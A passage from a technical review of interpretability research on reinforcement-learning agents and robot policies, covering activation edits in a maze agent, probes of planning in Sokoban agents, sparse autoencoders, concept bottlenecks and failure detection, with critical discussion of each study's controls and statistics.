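Each channel of a convolutional layer is a grid of activations whose positions correspond to places in the image. One layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid, for a total of 32,768 activations. Mini and colleagues looked at these grids for mazes with the cheese in different places and found 11 channels that were active where the cheese was.

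They then resampled these channels, replacing their activations with those from another maze. If the channels carry only the cheese's location, resampling from a maze with cheese in the same place should change nothing, while resampling from a maze with cheese elsewhere should send the agent there. Across 200 mazes, resampling changed the most likely action at the decision square in 40% of cases when the cheese locations differed and in 11% when they matched.

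A second test covered every open square of 30 mazes and included 11 random channels as a control. It measured the average change in the action probabilities.

| Resampled channels | Source cheese in the same place | Source cheese anywhere |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Only the cheese channels had a larger effect when the cheese's location varied, which supports the hypothesis. But the effect was still 0.88 when the location stayed the same, 70% of the 1.26 measured when it varied, so most of the change did not depend on the cheese's location. Mini and colleagues concede that this result is weaker than they expected. The test may understate the role of location, because their procedure seems to draw a separate source maze for each channel, so the 11 channels in the right-hand column could have indicated 11 different locations.

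### Moving the goal by hand

Mini and colleagues also edited the channels directly. They changed only one activation out of 32,768, setting it to +5.5. It was in one of these channels, channel 55, at the position corresponding to a chosen target. The agent often went towards the target and ignored the real cheese, which is hard to explain as damage to the network.

To measure the effect, they removed the cheese and targeted every open square in turn. Their score for a target $t$ steps away is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the correct actions along the direct path:

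$$P=\Big(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1}\pi(a_i\mid s_i)\Big)^{1/t}$$

Here $\pi(a_i\mid s_i)$ is the probability that the agent takes the correct action $a_i$ in position $s_i$. In 13-by-13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 with the edit to channel 55 and 0.695 with one activation in each of the 11 channels set to +1.0.

These scores are per-step probabilities, not success rates for whole paths. If every step had a probability of 0.647, the agent would follow a ten-step path without error only $0.647^{10}\approx 1.3\%$ of the time. The average also combines targets with very different scores. Squares near the route to the top-right corner scored well, partly because the agent tends to go that way anyway, while the edit often failed for squares far from that route. Even for those distant squares, the edit raised the score above the unedited agent's.

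Placing real cheese on the target worked better than either edit, so the network must also process the cheese's location outside these 11 channels.

### Subtracting the cheese

Another kind of edit changes the whole layer. Mini and colleagues recorded the layer's activations at the agent's starting position, with and without cheese in the maze, and called the difference the cheese vector. Subtracting this vector from the activations as the agent moved through the maze made the agent much less likely to take the path to the cheese at decision squares.

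Part of this follows from arithmetic. If $A$ is the layer's state with cheese and $B$ its state without, then at the starting position

$$A-(A-B)=B$$

and the later layers receive exactly what they would receive if there were no cheese. The result is informative only because the same vector kept working after the agent had moved, and in other mazes whose cheese was within about two squares of the original position. In a few mazes, subtracting it had a different effect from hiding the cheese.

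Adding the cheese vector didn't make the agent more likely to seek cheese. A similar vector came from a maze altered so that its path reached further into the top-right corner. Adding this vector drew the agent to that corner, but subtracting it didn't keep the agent away.

Mini and colleagues describe the channels as representations of a goal, and the edits as access to the network's motivations. The results fit at least as well with a more modest reading, in which the channels record where the cheese is and the later layers turn that record into movement. On this reading, subtracting the vector hides the cheese from the network, and adding it has little effect because the network already registers the cheese. The edits control where the agent goes, but they don't locate whatever makes the agent go toward the cheese.

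### A maze agent built to be taken apart

Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg (2024), in *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability*, changed the network instead of the activations. They replaced each ReLU layer with a bilinear one, in which every output is the product of two weighted sums of the inputs. The new agents learned the maze game and three others about as well as a standard network. The advantage is that the weights alone reveal which input patterns drive an output. If $x$ is the input and $u$ and $v$ are the two sets of weights,

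$$(u\cdot x)(v\cdot x)=\tfrac14\big((u+v)\cdot x\big)^2-\tfrac14\big((u-v)\cdot x\big)^2$$

so one pattern raises the output and another lowers it. An output that combines several such products, as an action does, can depend on many patterns. Linear algebra then gives a list of patterns, called eigenvectors, ranked by their influence.

In the last hidden layer, many eigenvectors influenced each action. Oozeer and colleagues removed all but the strongest one for each action, and the agent still solved nearly 100% of the mazes. One eigenvector per action is therefore enough for the agent to navigate, at least in these mazes.

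Their ablation of the convolutional layers sounds similar but reveals much less. They kept only the strongest patterns for each channel and found that two were enough for full performance in 20 test mazes. But the identity above shows that a channel never has more than two patterns, so keeping two removes nothing. With one pattern per channel, the agent seems to have solved the mazes more slowly, though they also report that it failed with one, which is probably a misprint for zero. Removing the whole last convolutional layer only slowed the agent down, presumably because a connection that bypasses the layer still worked.

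Oozeer and colleagues also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a fact from a layer's activations, to detect cheese at one particular square. It was about 99% accurate at many points in the network, including the first layer. That layer has barely processed the image, so the accuracy mainly confirms that the cheese is visible. The ablations didn't remove the directions this probe relies on, so they don't show whether the agent uses them.

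### Reading a plan from a Sokoban agent

A probe is more informative when it predicts something that isn't in the image. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used probes to look for plans in an agent that plays Sokoban. The player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 board. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable.

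The agent has three recurrent layers, each storing 32 numbers for every square of the board. Before each move, it updates all three layers three times, and each update is called a tick. The agent is model-free, meaning its designers gave it no simulator for trying out moves.

For each square, Bush and colleagues asked which way the agent will next step onto it, and which way it will next push a box off it. The possible answers are up, down, left, right and never. If $g$ is the list of 32 activations for the square, the probe computes a score for each answer $k$,

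$$l_k=w_k\cdot g$$

and picks the highest. It has only $5\times 32=160$ weights, so it has little capacity to work out a plan by itself.

Most squares are never involved in another push, so a probe that always predicts "never" would usually be right. Bush and colleagues therefore used the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of a probe's "up" predictions that are correct) and recall (the share of true "up" squares it finds). Averaged over the five possible predictions, probes on the middle layer scored 0.93 for boxes and 0.86 for the agent. Probes given only the visible contents of the square scored 0.25 and 0.23.

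That baseline is weak because the recurrent layers combine information from the whole board. Adding the eight neighbouring squares raised the baseline for boxes to 0.52, still far below 0.93. An untrained network with the same layers would be a stricter comparison.

### How the plan develops

Plotting the probe's predictions on the board gives a map of arrows that usually link boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues tracked how this map changed from tick to tick. Routes grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, several at a time, and sometimes changed when two boxes were heading for the same target. When the researchers added a wall across a route after the first move, the arrows shifted to another route. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the arrows sometimes did not change.

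They also made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra ticks. The F1 score rose over these ticks, so the map became a better forecast of what the agent later did.

Specially built levels tested why the extra time helps. In each level, one box and its target are at the mouth of a corridor, and another box and target are at the far end. The near box is easy to push onto its target, but doing so blocks the corridor. The agent solved at least half the levels without extra time when the corridor had length 2, but needed three extra steps to do so when it had length 14. This fits a plan that spreads back from the far end, which would take longer in a longer corridor.

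A correlation pattern compares one unit at a time with the current action, while a probe combines many units and can forecast an event dozens of moves away. Both rely on recorded activity, so they show what information an observer can read from it, but not that the agent uses that information.

### Making the agent take the long way

To test this, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long route, either for the agent or for a box. Left alone, the agent takes the short one. They edited a square's activations by adding the probe's own weights for the desired answer:

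$$g' = g + w_k$$

They added the weights for "never" along the short route at every step. They also added the weights for the correct direction at the start of the long route until the agent or the box had set off. An edit succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. The control used random vectors of similar size. Each condition covered 200 levels, made by rotating and reflecting 25 designs, and used five probes, either separately trained or random.

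| Edited layer | Agent's route: probe | Agent's route: random | Box's route: probe | Box's route: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors did surprisingly well because there are only two routes, so anything that steers the agent away from the short one can count as a success. Their results varied between probes, with a standard deviation of up to 38 percentage points. The probe's vectors clearly do more than disturb the agent. When Bush and colleagues left out the "never" part, success fell much further for the agent's route than for the box's. The agent's high scores therefore depend heavily on closing the short route, and the box edits are better evidence that the written direction itself guides behaviour.

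Results on another set of 200 levels are more convincing. These levels also have a corridor that the agent can block, and without extra time the agent fails all of them. Bush and colleagues edited the agent's activations to represent a step into the corridor, a push that moves the box out of the way, or both. With the right layer and strength, the agent then solved levels it would otherwise have failed. A general disturbance can easily make an agent take a detour, but it is much less likely to make it solve a puzzle. In the second layer, writing in the agent's step worked well, but writing in the box's push did no better than random vectors.

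### Accurate probes with little effect

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, tested similar probes on a separately trained agent of the same design, using standard hard levels. They changed the activations $h$ only as far as necessary to raise the probe's reading to a chosen value $\alpha$:

$$h'=h+\frac{p}{\lVert p\rVert^2}\,\max(0,\ \alpha-h\cdot p)$$

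where $p$ is the probe's weights. If $p=(1,2)$ and $h=(1,1)$, the reading is 3. To raise it to 8, the edit adds (1, 2), which gives (2, 3). If the reading is already above 8, the edit adds nothing.

They counted how often an edit changed the agent's action as intended. Their "best case" counted a success if any of three alternatives worked. The last column shows the chance that at least one of three independent tries would succeed if each succeeded at the average rate.

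| What the probe predicts | F1 (out of 100) | Average success | Best case | Three independent tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of box pushes | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% | 87% |
| Direction of agent's moves | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% | 20% |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% | 16% |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% | 13% |

The probe for the next box is slightly more accurate than the one for the agent's moves, but using either one to edit the activations has very little effect. A probe's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to what the agent uses.

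Taufeeque and colleagues introduced the best case because the agent seemed to resist edits that would get a box stuck. The agent may resist such edits, but the higher percentages are not evidence that it does, because allowing three tries would raise them anyway.

The 7.1% is also far below the 90% or more that Bush and colleagues found for the agent's route. The two agents came from different training runs, but the difference between the tests probably matters more. Bush and colleagues edited a whole route in levels with two workable solutions, whereas Taufeeque and colleagues edited one square, often to represent a move that made no sense in the level. The other squares still held the old plan, and they suspect that this contradiction made the network malfunction. When they stopped editing, the agent usually returned to a better plan.

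### Channels that hold the plan

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up on the same network, explains some of the gap between accuracy and effect. The researchers inspected all 96 channels of the three layers and labelled 59 as path channels, which are active at squares where the agent or a box will later move in a particular direction. Editing the channels for box and agent movement changed the action as intended in 88.1% of cases. Editing only the agent-movement channels did so in 53.2%, compared with 20.7% for the earlier probe. The 53.2% figure is low partly because these channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box.

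The follow-up concludes that probes find "a predictive, not causal representation", because they also give weight to channels that only correlate with the plan. Suppose two units always have the same activation, but the later layers use only the first. A probe that puts all its weight on the second can predict the plan perfectly, but editing activations along the probe's weights won't change what the agent does.

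Editing the channels that pass on the next action succeeded 99.7% of the time. These channels feed the output almost directly, so this result provides little information about planning. Replaying the last policy layer of the simulated rat has the same limitation.

Because the channels have readable labels, the connections between them can be interpreted too. Some connections extend a path by one square in its current direction, and others turn it around a corner. Walls produce negative activations that travel back along a path and erase it. In one level, Taufeeque and colleagues forced the negative activations at a wall to be positive, and the planned path ran through the wall. Strengthening the path-extending connections by a factor of 1.4 let the network solve a 40-by-40 level, though it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards. The analysis focuses on one network, but the same types of connection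 appeared in four others.

This also bears on whether the agent searches, meaning it compares several plans and picks the best. Bush and colleagues think it does, and liken the process to a search from both ends at once. The 2024 study tentatively concluded that the agent doesn't search, because it found no sign that the network stores a value for each plan. In the follow-up, rival paths suppress each other until the stronger one wins, which is a kind of search, though cruder than a chess program's. A path's strength works somewhat like a value but doesn't reflect the path's length. Shorter paths tend to win because they connect first.

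### States the network never reaches by itself

Like an ablation, an edit can put the network into a state that never occurs naturally. In the maze agent, editing channel 55 makes that channel signal cheese at the target while the other ten cheese channels signal none. Grant and colleagues tested three common editing methods in language models and found that each produced states that, as a group, lay measurably outside the natural range.

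More worryingly, an edit may produce the predicted behaviour for the wrong reason. Grant and colleagues built small networks in which a pernicious state, one that activates a normally unused pathway, still produces the output the experimenter's hypothesis predicts. This doesn't matter if someone only wants to steer the agent. It does matter if they claim that the agent normally finds cheese by means of channel 55, because that is a claim about which pathway the agent uses.

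Unnatural states can also hide a real effect. In both Sokoban agents, edits stopped working when they were too strong, and Taufeeque and colleagues saw the agent act at random. A low success rate may therefore mean that the edit broke the network, not that the agent does not use the information.

Gentler interventions reduce the problem. The 2025 study ablated each channel by setting its previous value to zero and recomputing its activation from the previous observation alone. This kept the channel close to its normal range but prevented it from holding a plan. Ablating the 59 path channels this way lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Ablating a random 37 of the path channels still lowered it by 41.3%, so the difference isn't due only to the number of channels ablated.

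Software can flag suspicious edits automatically. *reward-lens* (2026), a toolkit for the models that score language models' answers during training, measures how far an edited state $a$ lies from the average natural state $\mu$:

$$D=\sqrt{(a-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(a-\mu)}$$

where $\Sigma$ describes how the activations normally vary together. By default it flags anything above 2. That threshold suits a single unit but not a whole layer: for 32 independent, normally distributed units, a perfectly natural state has a $D$ of about $\sqrt{32}\approx 5.7$. The toolkit then labels a flagged edit pernicious if it has a large effect on the output. An edit meant to change behaviour will always have one, so the label can't separate a hidden pathway from the normal one.

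The maze allows a more direct check, because the experimenter can put real cheese on the target square and record how the later layers respond. If editing channel 55 produces much the same activity in those layers, the edit probably works through the pathway the agent normally uses. If the agent walks to the same square but the later activity looks quite different, the edit is steering it in some other way.

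## Learned features in place of single units

Channel 55 was easy to edit because it mostly tracked the cheese. Many units respond to several things, and ablating such a unit disturbs all of them. Researchers therefore also use sparse autoencoders to find directions in activation space that each represent one quantity, and concept bottlenecks to make the policy choose actions based on a short list of concepts. These learned features and concepts can be better targets for recording and ablation than single units, but they need the same controls, because a feature that reliably predicts a movement can push the policy away from that movement.

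### Why one unit mixes several quantities

The small pole network described at the start had a unit with a weight of 3 on the pole's angle and 1 on its speed, so the unit's activation depended on both. Ordinary training doesn't favour units that each represent a single quantity.

Mixing becomes unavoidable when a layer represents more quantities than it has units. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) trained small networks to store five features in two dimensions, and called this superposition. It works if features are sparse, meaning each is absent most of the time. According to *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026), the total number of features is then far larger than the number of units, but the number active at any moment is far smaller.

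Two units can store three features as the states (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which point 120 degrees apart. The next layer computes a reading for each feature by taking the dot product of the state and that feature's direction, then applying a ReLU. When only the first feature is present, the dot products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so the readings are 1, 0 and 0. When the first two are present together, the state is (0.5, 0.87) and both of their readings drop to 0.5, so the scheme is accurate as long as features rarely occur together.

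Clamping the first unit to zero lowers the first feature's reading from 1 to 0, but it also lowers the readings of the other two features from 1 to 0.75. The ablation therefore harms every behaviour that uses any of the three.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained on recordings of the first. It turns a layer's state $h$ into a list of feature activations $z$, then rebuilds the state from them:

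$$z=\text{ReLU}(Wh+b), \qquad \hat h = c+\sum_i z_i d_i$$

Each $d_i$ is a direction of length 1 in activation space. Training chooses the directions, the weights $W$ and the constants $b$ and $c$ to minimise

$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i z_i$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second keeps most features at zero. Some versions drop the second term and keep only the largest activations.

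An encoder that multiplies the state by the three directions above turns (1, 0) into the code (1, 0, 0), and decoding with the same directions recovers the state exactly. The encoder turns (0.5, 0.87) into (0.5, 0.5, 0), which decodes to (0.25, 0.43), half the original state.

To edit one feature without adding such errors, an experimenter can change only that feature's contribution:

$$h'=h+(\alpha-1)\,z_i d_i$$

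Setting $\alpha$ to 0 removes the feature, and a value above 1 amplifies it. Removing the first feature changes the state (1, 0) to (0, 0) but doesn't affect (−0.5, 0.87), where the feature is inactive. Clamping the first unit couldn't do this, because it would give the unit the same value in both states.

As with zeroing a unit, removing a feature that is nearly always on shifts the layer's state at every step.

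### Concept bottlenecks

Raman, Milani and Fang (2026), in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, describe policies that answer a list of yes-or-no questions about the situation, such as whether a paddle is right of centre, and then choose an action. An experimenter knows where to intervene because the choice depends only on those answers. *LICORICE* (2024) randomly changed such answers with a probability of 0.2, and the agents' reward rose as more of the answers were corrected. In one environment, changing only the answer about whether a door was open changed the agent's action.

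Raman and colleagues call a concept decision-relevant if the agent would confuse states that need different actions without it. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the return to expect after action $a$ in state $s$, with future rewards discounted by $\gamma$ per step, and let $\varepsilon$ be the largest difference in $Q$ between two states with identical answers. They prove that the bottleneck costs at most

$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

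in return. The guarantee is weak: with $\gamma=0.99$ it comes to $20{,}000\,\varepsilon$, while an agent that earns at most 1 per step can't have a discounted return above 100. The criterion itself is more useful, because it explains why some bottlenecks fail.

### Sixty-four concepts for a Go player

*Prism* (Pravetz, 2026) added a bottleneck to agents that had already learned Go on a 7-by-7 board. Two agents had learned from reward and a third by imitating GnuGo, a Go program. Pravetz froze the part of each network that turns the board into 128 numbers, grouped those numbers into 64 clusters with K-means, and called each cluster a concept. A second policy then learned to play from the cluster's label alone. For the strongest reward-trained agent, this second policy beat GnuGo in 99.1% of games, and the original agent did so in 98.5%.

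Pravetz overrode the concept with five alternatives in each of 500 positions, and the chosen move changed in 69.4% of the 2,500 interventions. Pravetz concludes that the concepts drive the agent's decisions, but this was certain beforehand for the second policy, which receives only the concept label and the rules' limits on legal moves. The 69.4% measures how often two concepts lead to different moves. The reported p-value matches a test against a rate of 50%, but the rate would be zero if concepts had no effect.

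It remains unclear whether the original agent relies on these clusters. To test this, an experimenter could shift the agent's 128 numbers from one cluster's centre to another's and see whether the agent makes the move that the second policy associates with the new cluster.

The ablation test substitutes a random legal move whenever a concept comes up, without deleting any activity, so it measures how much random play in those positions lowers the win rate. Ablating one concept, which came up in 15.4% of positions, lowered the win rate by 48.2 percentage points to 51.8%. Ablating the most common concept, which came up in 33.0% of positions, lowered it by only 9.4 points. A concept's frequency is therefore a poor guide to its importance, though the first concept may simply cover positions where one bad move loses the game. Pravetz describes the 51.8% win rate as near the level of random play,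 although a random player wins only 3.5%.

Beating GnuGo on this small board also takes little strategy. One policy that gave the same output for every position won 97.2% of its games. The concepts depend on how K-means is initialized. Groupings from different initializations had an adjusted Rand index of 0.21 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is a perfect match), so another run might produce no equivalent of the critical concept.

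The method failed on Breakout, where the score per life fell from 15.1 to 0.3, the level of random play. Pravetz points out that the right action depends on how the ball is moving, which a cluster of similar frames doesn't preserve. The original agent played well from the same features, so they must have contained this information, and the clustering discarded it. In Raman and colleagues' terms, the clusters merged states that need opposite actions.

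### Rule-learning agents

*Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that plays the Game of Hidden Rules (GOHR). The agent sorts nine coloured objects into four buckets, and the game accepts or rejects each move according to a hidden rule. There are two possible rules. Both sort objects by shape, but no shape goes in the same bucket under both. The agent's first move is therefore a guess, and its outcome identifies the rule.

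The agent is a transformer, the type of network used in language models. It first learned to imitate successful moves from a scripted program and then learned from reward. Tan and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on its activity at the points where it chooses an object and a bucket. One feature was active when the agent began an episode by sending a circle to bucket 1. This move succeeded about half the time, as expected from a guess between two rules.

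For each shape and bucket, they selected the features that were right at least 80% of the time they fired. At least one selected feature fired in 78.5% of the decisions that involved a given shape, and in all of those that involved a given bucket. But as a group, the selected features were right only 72.2% of the time for shapes and 51.3% for buckets. Pooling features adds up their false alarms, while their correct decisions can overlap. For example, if three features fire on the same eight correct decisions, and each also fires on two wrong ones that the others don't, each feature is right 80% of the time. The group is right only $8/14\approx 57\%$ of the time.

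Tan and colleagues described these features but didn't ablate or edit any, so it is unknown whether the agent uses them. Their autoencoder was also trained to predict the agent's action scores, which makes features for the chosen bucket less surprising. A match with human labels is weak evidence in any case. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that autoencoders with some parts frozen at random values came within 3 to 8% of fully trained ones on a related test.

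After a rejected guess in the game, an experimenter could reactivate the network's features for the rejected rule and check whether the agent sorts the next shape by that rule.

### When single units are enough

In their 2024 study of the Sokoban player, which learned from reward, Taufeeque and colleagues also trained sparse autoencoders on the 32 channel activations for each square. Every interpretable feature they found already existed in a single channel. In predicting the agent's next move, the autoencoder's features scored an average of 5.9 F1 points lower than the channels (for example, 76.2 against 85.1 for a move to the left).

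Some agents use very few units. Norton (2026), in *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained Atari agents whose image-processing layers kept their random starting weights. In three Pong agents, only 5, 7 and 11 units of the next layer were active. Removing the active units reduced play to chance. If the other units were silent, this was inevitable, because the later layers then received no information about the screen. Removing the units one at a time would reveal more about what each does.

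### Ranking features by what the robot does

Autoencoders are a more natural fit for large robot policies, because these policies deal with many objects, instructions and movements. Vision-language-action models such as OpenVLA and π0.5 learn mainly by imitating demonstrations rather than from reward. π0.5 has a backbone that processes images and words, and a separate action expert that produces the movements.

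Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, wanted to find features tied to events such as grasping or releasing an object. They located candidate moments from bends in the gripper's path, grouped similar moments into events, and ranked the features in four ways:

- by how sharply their activation changes around events
- by their average activation around events
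- by their average activation over the whole task
- at random, from features that fire at least once and that the other rankings didn't select.

The first ranking compares a feature's activations around an event with three shapes: a brief pulse, a step up and a step down. Suppose one feature has activations of 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 over five time steps and another has 0, 0, 1, 1, 1. The constant feature scores 0 on the first ranking, and the other scores 1.1 because it matches a step up. The second ranking uses average activation, so the constant feature ranks higher, with 5 against 0.6.

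They then zeroed the top features one at a time while the simulated robot carried out household tasks.

| Part of the network | No edit | Change at events | Average near events | Average over task | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 68.0% | 48.8% | 63.8% | 63.5% | 68.7% |
| π0.5 backbone, layer 11 | 96.8% | 94.2% | 94.7% | 94.0% | 95.8% |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 5 | 96.4% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 73.0% |
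| π0.5 action expert, layer 17 | 96.4% | 15.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 89.3% |

In OpenVLA, the features that change at events mattered most. In the action expert, removing almost any highly ranked feature made the robot fail, whichever ranking had selected it. Jin and colleagues interpret this as broad sensitivity rather than selectivity for events.

The size of the edits probably explains much of the collapse. The highly ranked features tend to be strongly active, so zeroing one changes the layer's activations a lot. Random features are a weak control for this because the autoencoder allows only about 64 of the action expert's 1,024 features to be active at once, so zeroing a random one usually changes nothing.

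Jin and colleagues also ran a fairer comparison in layer 17, using a milder edit. They cut a selected feature's activation by 40%, then moved the layer's state by the same distance along other directions. Success fell from 99.0% to 77.0% with the learned feature, 79.5% with a direction from PCA, 83.0% with a single unit and 89.0% with a direction from a random set. The learned feature therefore did the most harm, but only by 2.5 percentage points over the PCA direction. These autoencoders had no more features than the layer had units, which limited their ability to separate quantities in superposition.

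The effects weren't task-specific either. Suppressing a feature lowered OpenVLA's success by 17.8 points on the task that supplied the event and by 17.3 points on a different task. Many of the features may serve movements that all the tasks share, such as reaching and grasping.

An autoencoder can also miss something the policy needs while appearing very accurate. At layer 31 of OpenVLA, the reconstructions captured 99.5% of the variance in activity, but replacing the real activity with them cut the robot's success rate from 68.0% to 34.8%. At layer 16 they captured 99.9%, but the robot never succeeded when they were used.

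### Features with names, and one that pushes backwards

Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, named features by a fixed rule. A feature could be called "moving down next", for example, only if that description was true at least 90% of the time the feature fired, both in the recordings used to choose the name and in new ones. They then clamped named features at 1.5 times their highest recorded activation while the simulated robot acted.

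In OpenVLA this worked for 12 of 14 movements. The share of steps in the named direction rose from at most 25% to at least 92%, while other features and random directions barely changed it. In π0.5, clamping the feature for one direction of movement moved the arm the opposite way. The share of steps in the named direction fell from 36% to 6%, whereas it was 48% with random features clamped. The network's gradients also showed the reversed effect, so the large clamp alone doesn't explain it. The feature may be part of a correction that restrains the movement it accompanies, but nobody has tested this.

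A feature's name therefore can't replace intervening on the feature. The choice of name also matters. In language models, *Steering LLMs?* (2026) found that features steered the output about as well as a trained add-on once a better method selected their labels.

### Detecting failures

Ahmed and colleagues also used the named features to raise an alarm when a task goes wrong. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a failed run gets a higher alarm score than a successful one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. The baseline was the same kind of detector applied to the raw activations.

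| Policy | Raw activations | Named features |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, three sets of tasks | 1.00, 0.91, 0.92 | 1.00, 0.89, 0.92 |
| π0.5, simulated | 0.988 | 0.991 |
| LingBot-VLA, two tasks | 0.60, 0.63 | 0.58, 0.72 |
| π0.5 on a real robot, two tasks | 0.74, 0.61 | 0.70, 0.60 |

The features detect failures about as well as the raw activations do, and a detector that uses them can list which named features triggered the alarm. On the real robot, neither the feature detector nor the raw-activation detector was reliably better than chance. The feature detector raised the alarm 10 to 28 steps after the failure began, compared with 49 to 158 steps for a rule based on time alone, so it does more than detect that a run is taking too long.

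The explanations were much less accurate than the alarms. A language model turned the list of features into a short diagnosis, which gave the right type of failure for only 15 of 48 failed OpenVLA runs.

The comparison does not include a detector that uses only the camera images and joint readings. As with the pole agents, a failure changes the network's inputs, and therefore its activity. A linear probe could detect the named concepts even in an untrained copy of π0.5's backbone, with a median AUROC of 0.87, because the images and joint readings pass through the backbone.

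The same gap weakens *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (Rogers, Lin and Brown, 2026), a study of early failure prediction. The researchers recorded 500 runs of OpenVLA on ten tasks and trained predictors on activations from its first layer, which has barely processed the image. AUROC was 0.81 with an autoencoder's features and 0.80 with raw activations. In the early and middle parts of a run, both predictors were more accurate than a baseline that always guesses the more common outcome at that time step.

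That baseline ignores which task the robot is doing, and success rates ranged from 12% to 80% between tasks. Based on the ten rates Rogers and colleagues report, a predictor given only the task would reach an AUROC of about 0.70 over the 500 runs. Their predictor scored 0.68 in the first 80 steps, so its early warnings may mostly reflect how hard the task is. Jin and colleagues did include a task-only baseline in a similar test, and it was right 54 to 64% of the time, compared with 79 to 93% for the features. But they averaged each feature over the whole run, including the part after things had gone wrong.

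Rogers and colleagues improved on how others measure early warning. They restored saved simulator states and reran the policy four times from each to estimate when a run could no longer succeed. Before that point, the features predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.71. With a strict threshold, an alarm based on them caught 33% of failures in time and went off in 14% of successful runs. With a loose threshold, it caught 88% of failures but went off in 64% of successful runs.

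Rogers and colleagues also looked for features that were most active in failed runs. One was most active when the robot stood almost still near its target, and 29 of the 30 runs in which it was most active failed, across four tasks. Three other features also had 29 failures in their top 30 runs, but all of those runs came from the task of putting two moka pots on a stove. Since 88% of runs at that task failed, a feature that was simply active during the task would average about 26 failures in 30. Rogers and colleagues sensibly call such features markers of an outcome, not causes, and they didn't intervene on any of them.

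### From demonstrations to reward

| Study | How the policy learned | Test of the features |
|---|---|---|
| Pravetz | Reward for two agents, imitation for one | Overriding concepts, random moves |
| Tan and colleagues | Imitation, then reward | None |
| Taufeeque and colleagues | Reward | Comparison with single channels |
| Jin and colleagues | Demonstrations | Zeroing and scaling while the robot acts |
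| Ahmed and colleagues | Demonstrations | Clamping while the robot acts |
| Rogers and colleagues | Demonstrations | None |

The strongest interventions come from policies that learned from demonstrations. The methods carry over to reinforcement learning, since an autoencoder needs only recordings and a way to write into the network, but the findings may not. A policy that imitates experts can drift into situations its demonstrations never covered, whereas an agent trained by trial and error has practised in many situations created by its own mistakes. The activity that accompanies failure could therefore be quite different between the two.

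Sparse autoencoders are also harder to apply to a small control network, because they are designed for data in which most features are absent most of the time, and a pole always has an angle and a speed. An autoencoder trained on the pole agent's 400 units might split the angle into ranges, such as "leaning far to the right", or learn features that are always on. To ablate an always-on feature, an experimenter should hold it at its average instead of setting it to zero. Moving the layer's activations the same distance in random directions would then show whether ablating the feature has a larger effect than a random change of that size.

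## How this evidence compares with other explanations of RL agents

Meyes and colleagues argue that experimenting on networks would bring "a new standard of scientific falsifiability" to research on transparency. The claim is partly justified, because researchers rarely test other explanations of reinforcement learning (RL) agents in ways that could prove them wrong. But an ablation alone doesn't make an explanation falsifiable, and researchers can test explanations of behaviour just as strictly by changing the game the agent plays.

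### What a falsifiable explanation has to do

A falsifiable explanation rules out some possible results. For such an explanation, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, ask for a stable part of the network that causes the behaviour, predictable effects from intervening on it, and clear criteria for success or failure.

For an agent that balances a pole, a specific claim might be that units 40 to 59 pass on the pole's speed. To test it, the experimenter replays a recorded episode and gives these units the activations they would have if the pole were moving twice as fast. If the claim is right, the agent's push will change about as much as it does when the observed speed is doubled, and the same edit to 20 random units will have far less effect. Any other result counts against the claim. The vaguer claim that these units "matter for control" is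 harder to refute, because almost any drop in performance would fit it.

Meyes and colleagues' own hypothesis about correlations was falsifiable at first, but they revised it to fit each new result.

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) object to a wider habit of trusting intuition, in which researchers find a picture convincing without stating which result would count against it. The methods they criticise include studies of single units, such as a 2019 ablation study by Meyes's group and Morcos's own work on selective units.

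### What the other methods ask

A saliency map highlights the parts of the input that most affected the output. Some methods calculate it from gradients, some blur or mask part of the image and measure the change in the output, and others read it from an attention module in the network. A surrogate is a simpler model, such as a decision tree or a short program, that imitates the agent. A behaviour summary shows a few well-chosen moments from the agent's behaviour.

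Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, reviews more than 250 papers published up to 2024.

| Method | Question | Works in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate policy | What simple rule approximates the agent's choices? | 34 |
| Saliency map | Which parts of the input affected this action? | 32 |
| Behaviour summary | What does the agent tend to do? | 29 |
| Map of internal activity | Which situations does the network represent alike? | 3 |

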